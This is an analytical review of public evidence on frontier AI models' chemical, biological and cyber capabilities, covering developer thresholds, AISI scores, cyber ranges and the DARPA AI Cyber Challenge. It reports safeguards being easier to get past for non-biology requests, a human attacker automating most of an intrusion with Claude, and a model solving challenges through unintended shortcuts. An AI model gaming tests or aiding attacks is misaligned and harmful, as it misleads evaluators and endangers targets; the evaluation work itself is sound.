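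MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, describes the CB-2 threshold as the point at which a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. The null result from the laboratory trial with novices therefore has almost no bearing on CB-2. Trained people can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they might gain a lot from a model that gives beginners little help.

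Anthropic has found this threshold increasingly hard to judge. When it released Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, and then about Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so conclusions from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

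The most recent decision concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the main results. People worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the estimate implies that people worked about seven times as fast with Mythos 5.2.

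The ideas came quickly, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time allowed without it. The laboratory trial gives some reason to distrust such opinions about what would have happened. Over its eight weeks, people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did.

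Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have changed its conclusion. Without such a figure, successive models can cross a threshold through steps that each seem too small to matter. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and is not convinced that Anthropic's method "will catch that day in advance".

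He doubts that the exercise would give warning of a jump in capability. It could still measure one well, because feasibility scores are at 3 or below, which leaves plenty of room to show a large improvement if Anthropic runs the exercise on a model that has made one. But Anthropic has to train the model first, and then find experts who can spare two days. MCNAIR also notes that the CB-2 assessment depends heavily on this kind of human effort, and that the latest new automated test it knows of dates from May 2026. If the improvement comes from better software around a model already in use, Anthropic may have no reason to repeat the exercise until the next release.

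Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, which limits the harm that a missed jump in capability could cause. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 is wrong, protection will depend on how well Fable's safeguards hold against skilled attackers and how carefully Anthropic vets the organisations that get Mythos.

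## Chemistry: what was tested and how thresholds treat it

Official reports and developers usually group chemistry with biology, but most of the detailed evidence is about biology. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published some separate chemistry scores in 2025. The leading developers published very few, although their weapons thresholds cover both.

### AISI's chemistry scores

AISI's chemistry question set has the same design as its biology set and about as many questions. Chemists with PhDs or similar experience scored 48%, compared with 38% for the biologists on their own set. A model first beat the chemists in the third quarter of 2024, about six months after a model first beat the biologists.

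The chemists' higher score may explain part of that delay. A model that scored 43% on both sets would have beaten the biologists but lost to the chemists.

By 2025 the best model scored 60% above the experts in biology, and AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up". AISI shows the best chemistry score only on a chart, but it gives 60% as the largest lead in either subject, so the score was between 48% (the chemists' own score) and 77% (60% higher). If it was 61%, the same as the best biology score, the model would lead the chemists by only 27%. Models may therefore answer chemistry questions as accurately as biology questions, even though their lead over experts is smaller in chemistry.

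AISI says in its summary's heading that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology", but in the text underneath, it makes that claim only for biology and says chemistry is catching up fast.

Chemists scored 38% on the troubleshooting questions, which was lower than on their full set, while biologists did better on troubleshooting than on their full set. AISI reports that every frontier model it tests now beats the experts at troubleshooting. The largest lead was again in biology, at almost 90% above the experts' score, so the best chemistry score was at most about 72% (0.38 × 1.9).

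| AISI's evidence | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' score on the full question set | 38% | 48% |
| First model to beat the experts | First quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Best model's score on the full set | About 61% | Between 48% and 77% |
| Experts' score on troubleshooting | 44% | 38% |
| Best model's score on troubleshooting | About 84% | Between 38% and 72% |
| Protocol-writing tasks | Two | One |
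| Groups of image-based questions | Three | None |
| Published comparison of people with and without a model | Virus-recovery protocols | None |

AISI published little on chemistry beyond short written questions, as the lower half of the table shows. A single protocol task, even if repeated many times, can't show whether models write good chemistry protocols in general. AISI checked some protocols in a laboratory but doesn't say whether the chemistry protocol was one of them. It also doesn't say which subject the "hard wet lab tasks" covered, at which novices succeeded with a model's help.

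The chemistry scores are reasonable evidence that models know a lot of chemistry and can give useful written advice about failed experiments, but they are almost no evidence about whether a model enables a person to do chemical work they couldn't do before.

### Why the evidence is thinner

The February 2026 edition of the International Report (Bengio et al.) states that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones. It also describes several obstacles to testing. Legal risk limits chemical studies as it does biological ones, and in chemistry it comes from national security laws and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even a lawful study might produce results that are dangerous to publish. Governments also classify much of the relevant information, especially about how states use AI.

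Researchers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks. In chemistry, they might ask people to make a pharmaceutical, with and without a model's help. This tests some of the laboratory skills needed to make a weapon, but it's hard to know how well the result carries over. The test can understate the risk if the medicine is harder to make than a weapon, or overstate it if the medicine is easier. Researchers could settle this by publishing a detailed comparison of the two, but that might help an attacker. A stand-in task also usually leaves out the difficulty of getting controlled materials, because the researchers supply everything.

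These legal limits apply to both chemistry and biology, so they can't explain why there is less evidence on chemistry. The gap more likely reflects priorities. Bengio and colleagues noted in January 2025 that biological weapons had become a central focus of AI safety summits. One plausible reason is that an infection can spread from person to person, while a chemical attack harms only the people exposed to it. Developers set their thresholds by the scale of harm, so a company with limited time for testing can reasonably start with biology, though it has less justification for presenting the result as a finding about both fields.

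The gap is harder to see because developers' reports often left out information that outsiders would need to judge the quality of the chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposed a standard for reporting these tests because none existed.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats chemical risk more separately, giving it its own section and comparing models on five sets of questions about chemical hazards and safety. One set contains 675 multiple-choice questions on toxicity and chemical safety. The report describes "alarming deficiencies" in the results of the safety tests. The five sets test knowledge and refusals, so they are further from practical work than AISI's troubleshooting questions. The report's framework for assessing chemical threats is also adapted from one for biological threats. But readers can at least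 see how models did in chemistry.

### What the January 2025 edition found

The first International Report discussed chemical weapons more directly than most developers did, but it had little evidence specific to these weapons. Bengio and colleagues focused on chemical and biological weapons because the materials are relatively easy to obtain and related information is widely available. They considered AI less likely to widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons, mainly because the materials are hard to get.

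Their finding that language models could write better plans than people with PhDs covered both chemical and biological weapons, but it was based on OpenAI's test of o1, which concerned biological threats. The title of their progress chart mentions chemical weapons, but all six measures for language models are about biological weapons. The closest the chart comes to chemistry is a test of how well general-purpose biological models, trained on scientific data, predict how proteins bind to small molecules, which matters for both medicines and chemical weapons. Accuracy on that test rose from 42% to 90% during 2024.

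Bengio and colleagues also warned that controls on materials might protect less than people assume, because skilled chemists can sometimes find ways around them and general-purpose AI can help them search. But producing a weapon in quantity, keeping it stable and delivering it remained technically complex, and even some state programmes had failed at these steps.

By February 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards biology. Bengio and colleagues still discuss chemical weapons, but their main finding about expert-level performance and their summary of why developers added safeguards in 2025 mention only tests relevant to biological weapons.

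### How developers' thresholds join the two

All three leading developers put chemistry and biology in the same risk category. OpenAI's category covers biological and chemical risk, while those in Anthropic's 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's framework also include radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could in principle base its conclusion about a category on tests in any one of its subjects.

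In practice, the ChemBio evaluations mostly tested biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examines the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists twelve tests or versions of tests. Only one, which Google DeepMind used, has a chemistry part. It comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the reviewers added the expert scores that Google DeepMind had left out, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat or came close to the experts on every test in the chart, apparently including the chemistry one.

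Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. The statement formally covered chemical as well as biological weapons, but Anthropic's misuse scenarios and the tests behind the decision focused on biology.

Given the same biology scores, Anthropic's tests would have led to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4 whether it was excellent or very poor at chemistry. The announcement is therefore not evidence that the model was dangerous in chemistry, or that it was safe.

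Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, covers the follow-up model and is no more informative. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations contains only a summary of biological results.

In 2026 Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the name of its thresholds but kept chemistry and biology together. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy "chemical and/or biological weapons", according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions. Anthropic made a single statement covering both subjects for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and gave a single finding for Claude Opus 5 in July, treating Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. OpenAI's finding that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had reached High also covered the biological and chemical domain as a whole.

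It makes sense to combine chemistry and biology in one threshold because some laboratory skills are useful in both, and toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, fall between the two. A joint threshold also lets a developer protect against chemical misuse without first proving that its model is dangerous in chemistry. If "and/or" has its usual meaning, strong evidence about biological weapons is enough to reach CB-1.

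The same wording makes it harder to justify concluding that a model has *not* reached a threshold, because the developer has to rule out both kinds of weapon. Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that its models fall short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Yet the most recent new automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knows of is about designing RNA sequences, which is biology, so a model could fail it and still be very capable in chemistry. Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 may have partly filled this gap, since one of its two scenarios was about rare earths and presumably stood in for chemical work.

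A joint threshold protects against chemical misuse only if the safeguards cover chemistry. AISI often found safeguards much easier to get past for harmful requests outside biology, partly because developers may build a monitoring program for just one kind of misuse. Its best-known evidence of progress, a rise in the expert effort needed to get past safeguards, comes from requests about biological misuse. AISI gives no separate figure for chemistry, so it is unclear whether safeguards against chemical misuse improved as much.

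### The barriers that remain

Someone who gets good chemical advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, discusses an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design program so that it proposed toxic molecules. The review points out that making such compounds takes expertise, controlled ingredients and specialised equipment "far beyond the capabilities of most non-state actors". It also warns that language models can invent chemical reactions or give false safety instructions, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors.

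In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a similar view from some experts, who argue that novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The three works cited for this view are all about biological weapons. The argument probably applies to chemistry too, but materials and production matter more there, because a pathogen can multiply from a small sample while a chemical attacker has to produce the whole quantity. Controls on materials and production are therefore more valuable in chemistry.

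Other experts are less reassured by these barriers. Bengio and colleagues cite an argument that general-purpose AI makes developing biological or chemical weapons somewhat easier than internet access alone does, although that source is also mainly about biology. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* states confidently that synthesis is difficult, but it raises a similar concern that models that lower the barriers even slightly could act as "force multipliers" for people who want to cause harm. It also describes automated and remotely operated laboratories as a high-risk case, because an AI system that designed a dangerous compound might be connected to machines that could make it. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered full laboratory automation still difficult, partly because machines fail.

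The two sides disagree mainly about what stops attackers now. If attackers lack materials and equipment, improved written advice will add little, and models' scores on AISI's chemistry tests could keep rising without much change in the danger. If attackers mostly lack knowledge, including knowledge of how to get around controls, the same scores are more worrying. AISI's published tests don't measure whether models help people get past those controls, and there may be good security reasons to keep such results private. Until someone can test this safely, the public evidence supports the claim that models outperform chemists on some written questions, but it doesn't establish whether any particular model has reached a threshold for chemical weapons.

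## Cyber: what was measured in 2025

Tests of hacking have an advantage over tests in biology and chemistry because an evaluator can let a model do the work itself, on computers set up for the purpose, and check automatically whether it succeeded. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the evaluator hides a short piece of text (the flag) that the model can read only by finding and exploiting a security weakness.

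### Four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Experience a person would need | People at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, but some technical skill | Data analysts, engineers |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
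| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or expertise in one part of the field | Ransomware developers, security analysts |
| Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of attack and defence | Veterans of the field |

In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By the time of the Trends Report, the best models succeeded 50% of the time on average. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

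A single success would be enough to support the claim that the model could complete "any" expert tasks. If there were 20 expert tasks and AISI made its usual ten attempts at each, that would be one success in 200 attempts. AISI doesn't state how many expert tasks the model completed. The result shows that expert tasks were no longer entirely out of reach, but not that anyone could rely on a model to do them.

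AISI also defines "apprentice" in two ways, as one to three years of experience in its glossary (used in the table) and as less than one year in its summary's list of milestones. The glossary is probably right, because each of its levels starts where the previous one ends, at three years and at ten. The summary's definition would leave no level for a task suited to someone with two years' experience.

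The scores are the same under either definition, but their interpretation changes. Models started completing expert-level tasks in 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. Under the summary's definition, this is a jump from less than one year of experience to more than ten, or at least tenfold. Under the glossary's definition, the starting point could be as high as three years, so the jump could be little more than threefold. The 50% score is more impressive under the glossary's definition, because the tasks would challenge someone with up to three years in the job and not just a beginner.

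Under both definitions, the milestone is only the hardest level at which models had any success. Models failed more than nine in ten apprentice tasks in 2023, and the best models of 2025 still failed half of them, so the milestone does not mean that models worked like apprentices in 2023 or like experts in 2025.

### How long a task models could complete

AISI found that the 50% time horizon for its cyber tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months or faster. These figures are based on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person.

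*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), a separate study, used recorded times and got a similar answer. It describes two contests in March 2025 that Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, opened to AI agents. In the larger one, Cyber Apocalypse, 8,129 human teams registered to attempt 62 challenges. The contest's host recorded how long the median participant took between first opening a challenge and submitting its flag. Petrov and Volkov used these times to estimate a 50% time horizon of about one hour. The estimate varied with the share of top human teams they counted as experts, but stayed within the same order of magnitude.

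The agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different tasks and timed people differently, but it supports "about an hour" only as a rough figure. Cyber Apocalypse ran for six days, and a clock that starts when someone opens a challenge could keep running while they sleep or work on another one. That would overstate how long the challenges took, and therefore how capable the AI agents were.

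### Nine flags on one network

A cyber range is a network of computers that imitates a possible target. AISI built one with nine flags that together make up a multi-step attack. Each flag takes several actions to reach. AISI published results for the first three. Models became better at reaching the first, which was the easiest, but success rates on the second and third remained low.

AISI reports how models performed on each flag in isolation, so these results are weaker evidence about complete attacks than they seem. Even a model that scored high on all three flags might not get from the first to the third without help. AISI gives no results for the other six flags, so outsiders can't tell how far the best model could have gone. AISI also mentions no defenders trying to detect the intruder, and without them the range would be easier to attack than a guarded network.

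Some simple arithmetic shows why models can improve quickly at single steps and still fail at a whole attack. Suppose an attack has nine stages and a model has a 20% chance of getting past each one. Its chance of completing all nine is about one in two million. If the model improves to 50% per stage, which would look like a large gain on a test of single skills, its chance of completing the attack is still only:

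0.5^9 ≈ 0.2%

At higher success rates, by contrast, an improvement that looks modest on a test of single skills can greatly raise the chance of completing the attack. Going from 80% to 95% per stage would raise that chance from 13% (0.8^9) to 63% (0.95^9). Models could therefore make little visible progress on a range for years and then complete it within a release or two.

Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly. An attacker can often retry a failed stage or look for another way in, which improves the odds. But long operations also cause problems that short challenges rarely reveal, because the model starts each challenge afresh and a mistake in one can't spoil the next. The February 2026 edition of the International Report describes AI systems that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation, and could not recover from simple errors without a person's help.

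Tests of single skills can also give the model information that an attacker wouldn't have. A capture-the-flag challenge always contains a weakness to find. Some tests provide the program's source code, and Bengio and colleagues warn that results from such tests do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker can't see.

A model's individual skills are still dangerous, because a person can combine them. According to Bengio and colleagues, people usually divided an operation into manageable parts and took over when the AI system failed. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. The models' poor results on AISI's ranges are therefore better evidence of what a model could do alone than of what a skilled group could do with one.

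### Benchmarks and hacking contests

Bengio and colleagues chart the best AI scores over time on four public cyber benchmarks and describe the progress as uneven. In CyberGym, a model has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. Cybench consists of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. The other two cover the automated exploitation of software and the analysis of malicious programs, which is mostly defensive work.

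The rising scores on CyberGym and Cybench fit AISI's finding that models got better at apprentice-level tasks. But a better CyberGym score doesn't show that a model can take over a computer, because making a program misbehave is often only the first step towards controlling it. CyberGym also uses known flaws, so the skill would be most useful against organisations that haven't yet installed a published fix. Cybench is closer to an attack, since the model has to exploit a weakness to get the flag, but each task is a separate puzzle.

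Contest results varied even more. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that one AI system placed in the top 3% in picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals. This is compatible with AISI's report of a first success on an expert-level task, because AISI could pick out one success from many attempts by many models, while the PlaidCTF result covers one system in one contest.

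A high ranking also depends on who else takes part. In AI vs. Humans, the smaller of the two contests that Petrov and Volkov describe, the best AI agent solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 20th. That put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. In Cyber Apocalypse, the larger contest, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and placed in the top 10% of registered teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one.

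Palisade's own agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 19 of 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans but only 5 of 62 in Cyber Apocalypse a week later. Every challenge in the first contest could run on the agent's own machine, while about two-thirds of those in the second required it to interact with other computers. Petrov and Volkov explain that they hadn't designed the software around the model for such interaction. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the model, but it illustrates that success on self-contained puzzles can be a poor predictor of success on a network.

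### Checking the 77% figure

The International Report's best-known cyber statistic is that an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition. The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Teams built systems to find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, for which the organisers had planted most of the vulnerabilities.

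DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives only combined results for the planted flaws. Together, the competitors' systems found 54 and fixed 43. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gave the same combined results and put the number of planted flaws at 70, which made the share found 77%. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* also attributed the 77% to the finalists combined. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the share found to 86% and the share fixed to 68%.

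The International Report's descriptions differ from DARPA's and from one another.

| Account | Who found the flaws | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| International Report, October 2025 update | One AI system | 77% of the planted flaws |
| February 2026 edition, executive summary | An AI agent | 77% of the flaws "present in real software" |
| February 2026 edition, key points on cyberattacks | An AI agent, which placed in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams | 77% of the flaws in real software |
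| February 2026 edition, main text | One AI system | 77% of the planted flaws, and some others |
| DARPA's original figures | All the finalists' systems together | 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) |
| DARPA's corrected figures | All the finalists' systems together | 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) |

All four of the International Report's versions credit one system with the combined result. The executive summary also leaves out that the flaws were planted. A reader could easily conclude that an AI agent found three-quarters of all the flaws in some ordinary software. Nobody could measure that share, because the total number of flaws in ordinary software is unknown.

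The top-5% ranking almost certainly comes from a contest other than DARPA's. Only AI systems competed in DARPA's final, so no system could have ranked among mostly human teams there. The description matches AI vs. Humans, a contest with 403 teams in which the best agent placed in the top 5%. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a copy of the press release, gives the ranking without the 77% figure. Someone probably merged two accurate results while condensing the chapter.

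No system found all 54 flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' records. Several of them had competed in it or helped to run it. They report that Team Atlanta's winning system failed on every challenge based on one Java project, where other systems found a flaw. Team Atlanta earned 79.6 points for proving that flaws existed, at no more than two points each, so it must have proved at least 40. The organisers may not have planted all of these.

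### What the contest showed about AI

The corrected 86% measures language models combined with conventional security tools, especially fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without a language model on the same software, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competitors' systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing had missed, or about 76%. That figure is better evidence of what AI added, although longer fuzzing might have found more, and a few teams had also improved their conventional tools.

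The systems also had some help with the search. The organisers placed 30 of the 63 flaws in recent changes to the code and showed the systems which lines had changed, usually a few hundred to about 1,400. This imitates a developer checking new code before accepting it. An attacker looking for a way into an unfamiliar program would usually have much more to read. To prove a flaw, a system only had to find an input that made the program behave abnormally, for example by crashing, and didn't have to break into anything.

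The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of them in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Every finalist's system found at least one. These flaws are stronger evidence than the planted ones because the systems were searching software that people already used, with no guarantee that there was anything to find.

Systems in DARPA's competition found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal of August 2024 and 86% a year later. Better models were probably part of the reason, but the organisers had also changed the challenges and the rules, and given the remaining teams more freedom and support, so the increase doesn't measure how fast models improved.

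The final required about 143 hours of operation without human help, which caused more trouble than the flaws did. Zhang and colleagues found that stability explained most of the differences in score. Two of the top three systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. These were mostly failures of the software around the models, but an attacker who wanted a model to work alone for days would have to solve similar problems.

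A defender who finds a flaw can fix it, while an attacker still has to carry out the rest of the attack. In that respect, the contest is better evidence that AI could help defenders than that it could conduct attacks. But as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in their October 2025 update, an attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. Fixes can also be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code write patches for the contest's flaws, experts found mistakes in 38% of the patches that had passed every automatic check.

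### How the evidence stood at the end of 2025

The two official accounts agree that models were improving quickly at individual hacking skills but were still poor at carrying out long sequences of them. The errors in the 77% figure don't change this, because AISI's private tests and the public benchmarks show the same improvement without it.

Bengio and colleagues are less consistent about attacks in the real world. In their key points they write that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously", but in the main text they write only that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack. The evidence supports the second statement better, because criminals have little reason to publish their methods and investigators may be unable to tell how much of an intrusion a model carried out by itself. AISI's range results make the first statement plausible for the models it tested,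 although better scaffolds might have improved their performance.

It was also unclear how long the weakness would last. Suppose a skilled person needs ten hours to complete a range, and a model's success depends only on the length of the task. If models had a one-hour horizon in mid-2025 and it doubled every eight months, they would complete the range half the time after about 27 months, in autumn 2027. If the horizon doubled every four months, which AISI's upper bound allows, they would reach that success rate in summer 2026. A developer deciding on safeguards in late 2025 therefore had good evidence that its models could not yet complete long attacks alone, but little reason to expect this to remain true for long. In 2026, AISI did find models that could complete whole ranges.

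## Cyber: developers' conclusions and the tests of 2026

None of the three leading developers concluded in 2025 that a model had crossed a cyber threshold. Google DeepMind reported alerts, OpenAI found that its models did not reach its High threshold, and Anthropic had no formal threshold. These conclusions were consistent with AISI's finding that models had useful hacking skills but could not yet combine them into a long attack. In 2026, however, AISI tested models that could complete whole simulated attacks, and OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached Critical, the top level of its framework.

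### Google DeepMind's alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it too, and so did Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Each time the company concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

To decide what to test, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of the work AI might take over. Google then tested models on the skills such attacks require, including staying hidden. The first set of tests has 50 challenges, each covering a single difficult task, and 12 are rated hard. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended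 shortcuts. Google counted those two because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

Google had expected the first set to become too easy, so it also built 13 challenges that each simulate a multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which was the main evidence that it remained below the CCL.

Google counts a challenge as solved if any one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. The score of 11 out of 12 is therefore less impressive than it looks, since the model may have failed most of its attempts. The 0 out of 13 is more reassuring, because at ten or more attempts per challenge, Gemini 3 Pro failed at least 130 times. That score doesn't show how close the model came, however, since a model that completes every stage but the last scores the same as one that fails at the start. Google also called these results preliminary and did not state how many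 completed challenges would have changed its conclusion.

Google reworded the critical capability level in September 2025, so its conclusions about Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro use different definitions. The change probably had less practical effect than the new wording suggests, because Google still interpreted its results by how much a model would reduce the cost of an attack.

The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to a passage from its model card that ConductAtlas reproduces. An alert that stays on for several models in a row gives little new warning. With 11 of its 12 hard challenges solved, the first set could measure almost no further improvement, so any further warning had to come from the harder set.

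### OpenAI's findings up to February 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had placed GPT-5, released the previous August, and the Codex models that followed GPT-5 below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that each earlier model fell short on at least one of three tests.

OpenAI chose the tests after studying past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. It found that every one had required the attacker to find advanced ways of exploiting software, carry out an operation from start to finish, and work consistently. It tests exploitation with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, full operations with its own Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of known flaws in web applications. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary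 but not sufficient for the High threshold, partly because its simulated networks have no defenders who might notice the attack.

On 18 November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* described the model as the company's most capable so far in cyber but still below the High threshold. OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". The next Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had significantly stronger cyber abilities, but OpenAI again placed it below High and later explained that the model was not consistent enough.

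GPT-5.3-Codex then passed all three tests, though it left some Cyber Range scenarios unsolved. The improvement was not obvious on every test. It did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, and on CVE-Bench it succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges, so the standard error of a 90% score could be as large as:

√(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ √34 ≈ 0.05

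A difference of three percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance. OpenAI had other evidence, including the Cyber Range, but the change of label does not necessarily mean a large improvement on every skill.

The new label was also a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). As with biology, the shorter version left out the distinction between a model that has reached a threshold and one that might have.

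### Anthropic without a threshold

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, so it could respond to a worrying result as it saw fit, and outsiders had no stated criterion for judging its response.

The missing threshold mattered because people were already misusing Anthropic's models. In November 2025, the company reported a largely automated intrusion that used Claude. The case shows that a model can contribute to real attacks even if its developer has never announced that the model crossed a threshold. People still made the critical decisions, so the case doesn't show that Claude could have run the operation alone.

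Anthropic took its clearest action on cyber in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic also withheld the model from general release, Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

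Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. One of their arguments, which Epoch AI reviews, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to any claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless, since a second model with similar abilities gives attackers another option.

### How the conclusions fitted the official evidence

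AISI's 2025 results support the developers' conclusions about complete attacks. OpenAI's High threshold covers operations against reasonably hardened targets, and models that seldom got past the first flag on an apparently undefended range were unlikely to manage those. Google's results were similar, with near-perfect scores on single skills but no completed attacks.

This comparison is limited because the Trends Report names no models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, partly makes up for this by listing the models AISI ran on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. They include GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from late 2025, none of which completed it. GPT-5.3-Codex didn't either, which suggests OpenAI was being cautious when it treated that model as High in February.

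But OpenAI's threshold has a second part, the automated discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, and the official evidence on this was less reassuring. AISI now dates the first success on an expert-level capture-the-flag task to April 2025, and AI systems in DARPA's contest found most of the planted flaws that August. Neither result contradicts OpenAI, because the AISI result was only a first success and DARPA's contest didn't require exploitation. But AISI's range results help to rule out only the first part of the threshold.

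The developers did allow for further progress, Google through its alerts and OpenAI by expanding its monitoring for misuse, but not with figures. OpenAI's prediction that its models would soon cross High came true, at least on a precautionary basis, 79 days later. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, which is about 243 days, it grows in that time by a factor of:

2^(79/243) ≈ 1.25

Even on AISI's slowest estimate, a model about 20% short of the required horizon in November would have been followed in February by one that met it. OpenAI's threshold is not defined by a time horizon, but the calculation illustrates that a finding of "not reached" is weak evidence that the next model will also fall short.

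### The first completed network

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from gathering information to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

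The conditions favoured the model. AISI told it to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial part.

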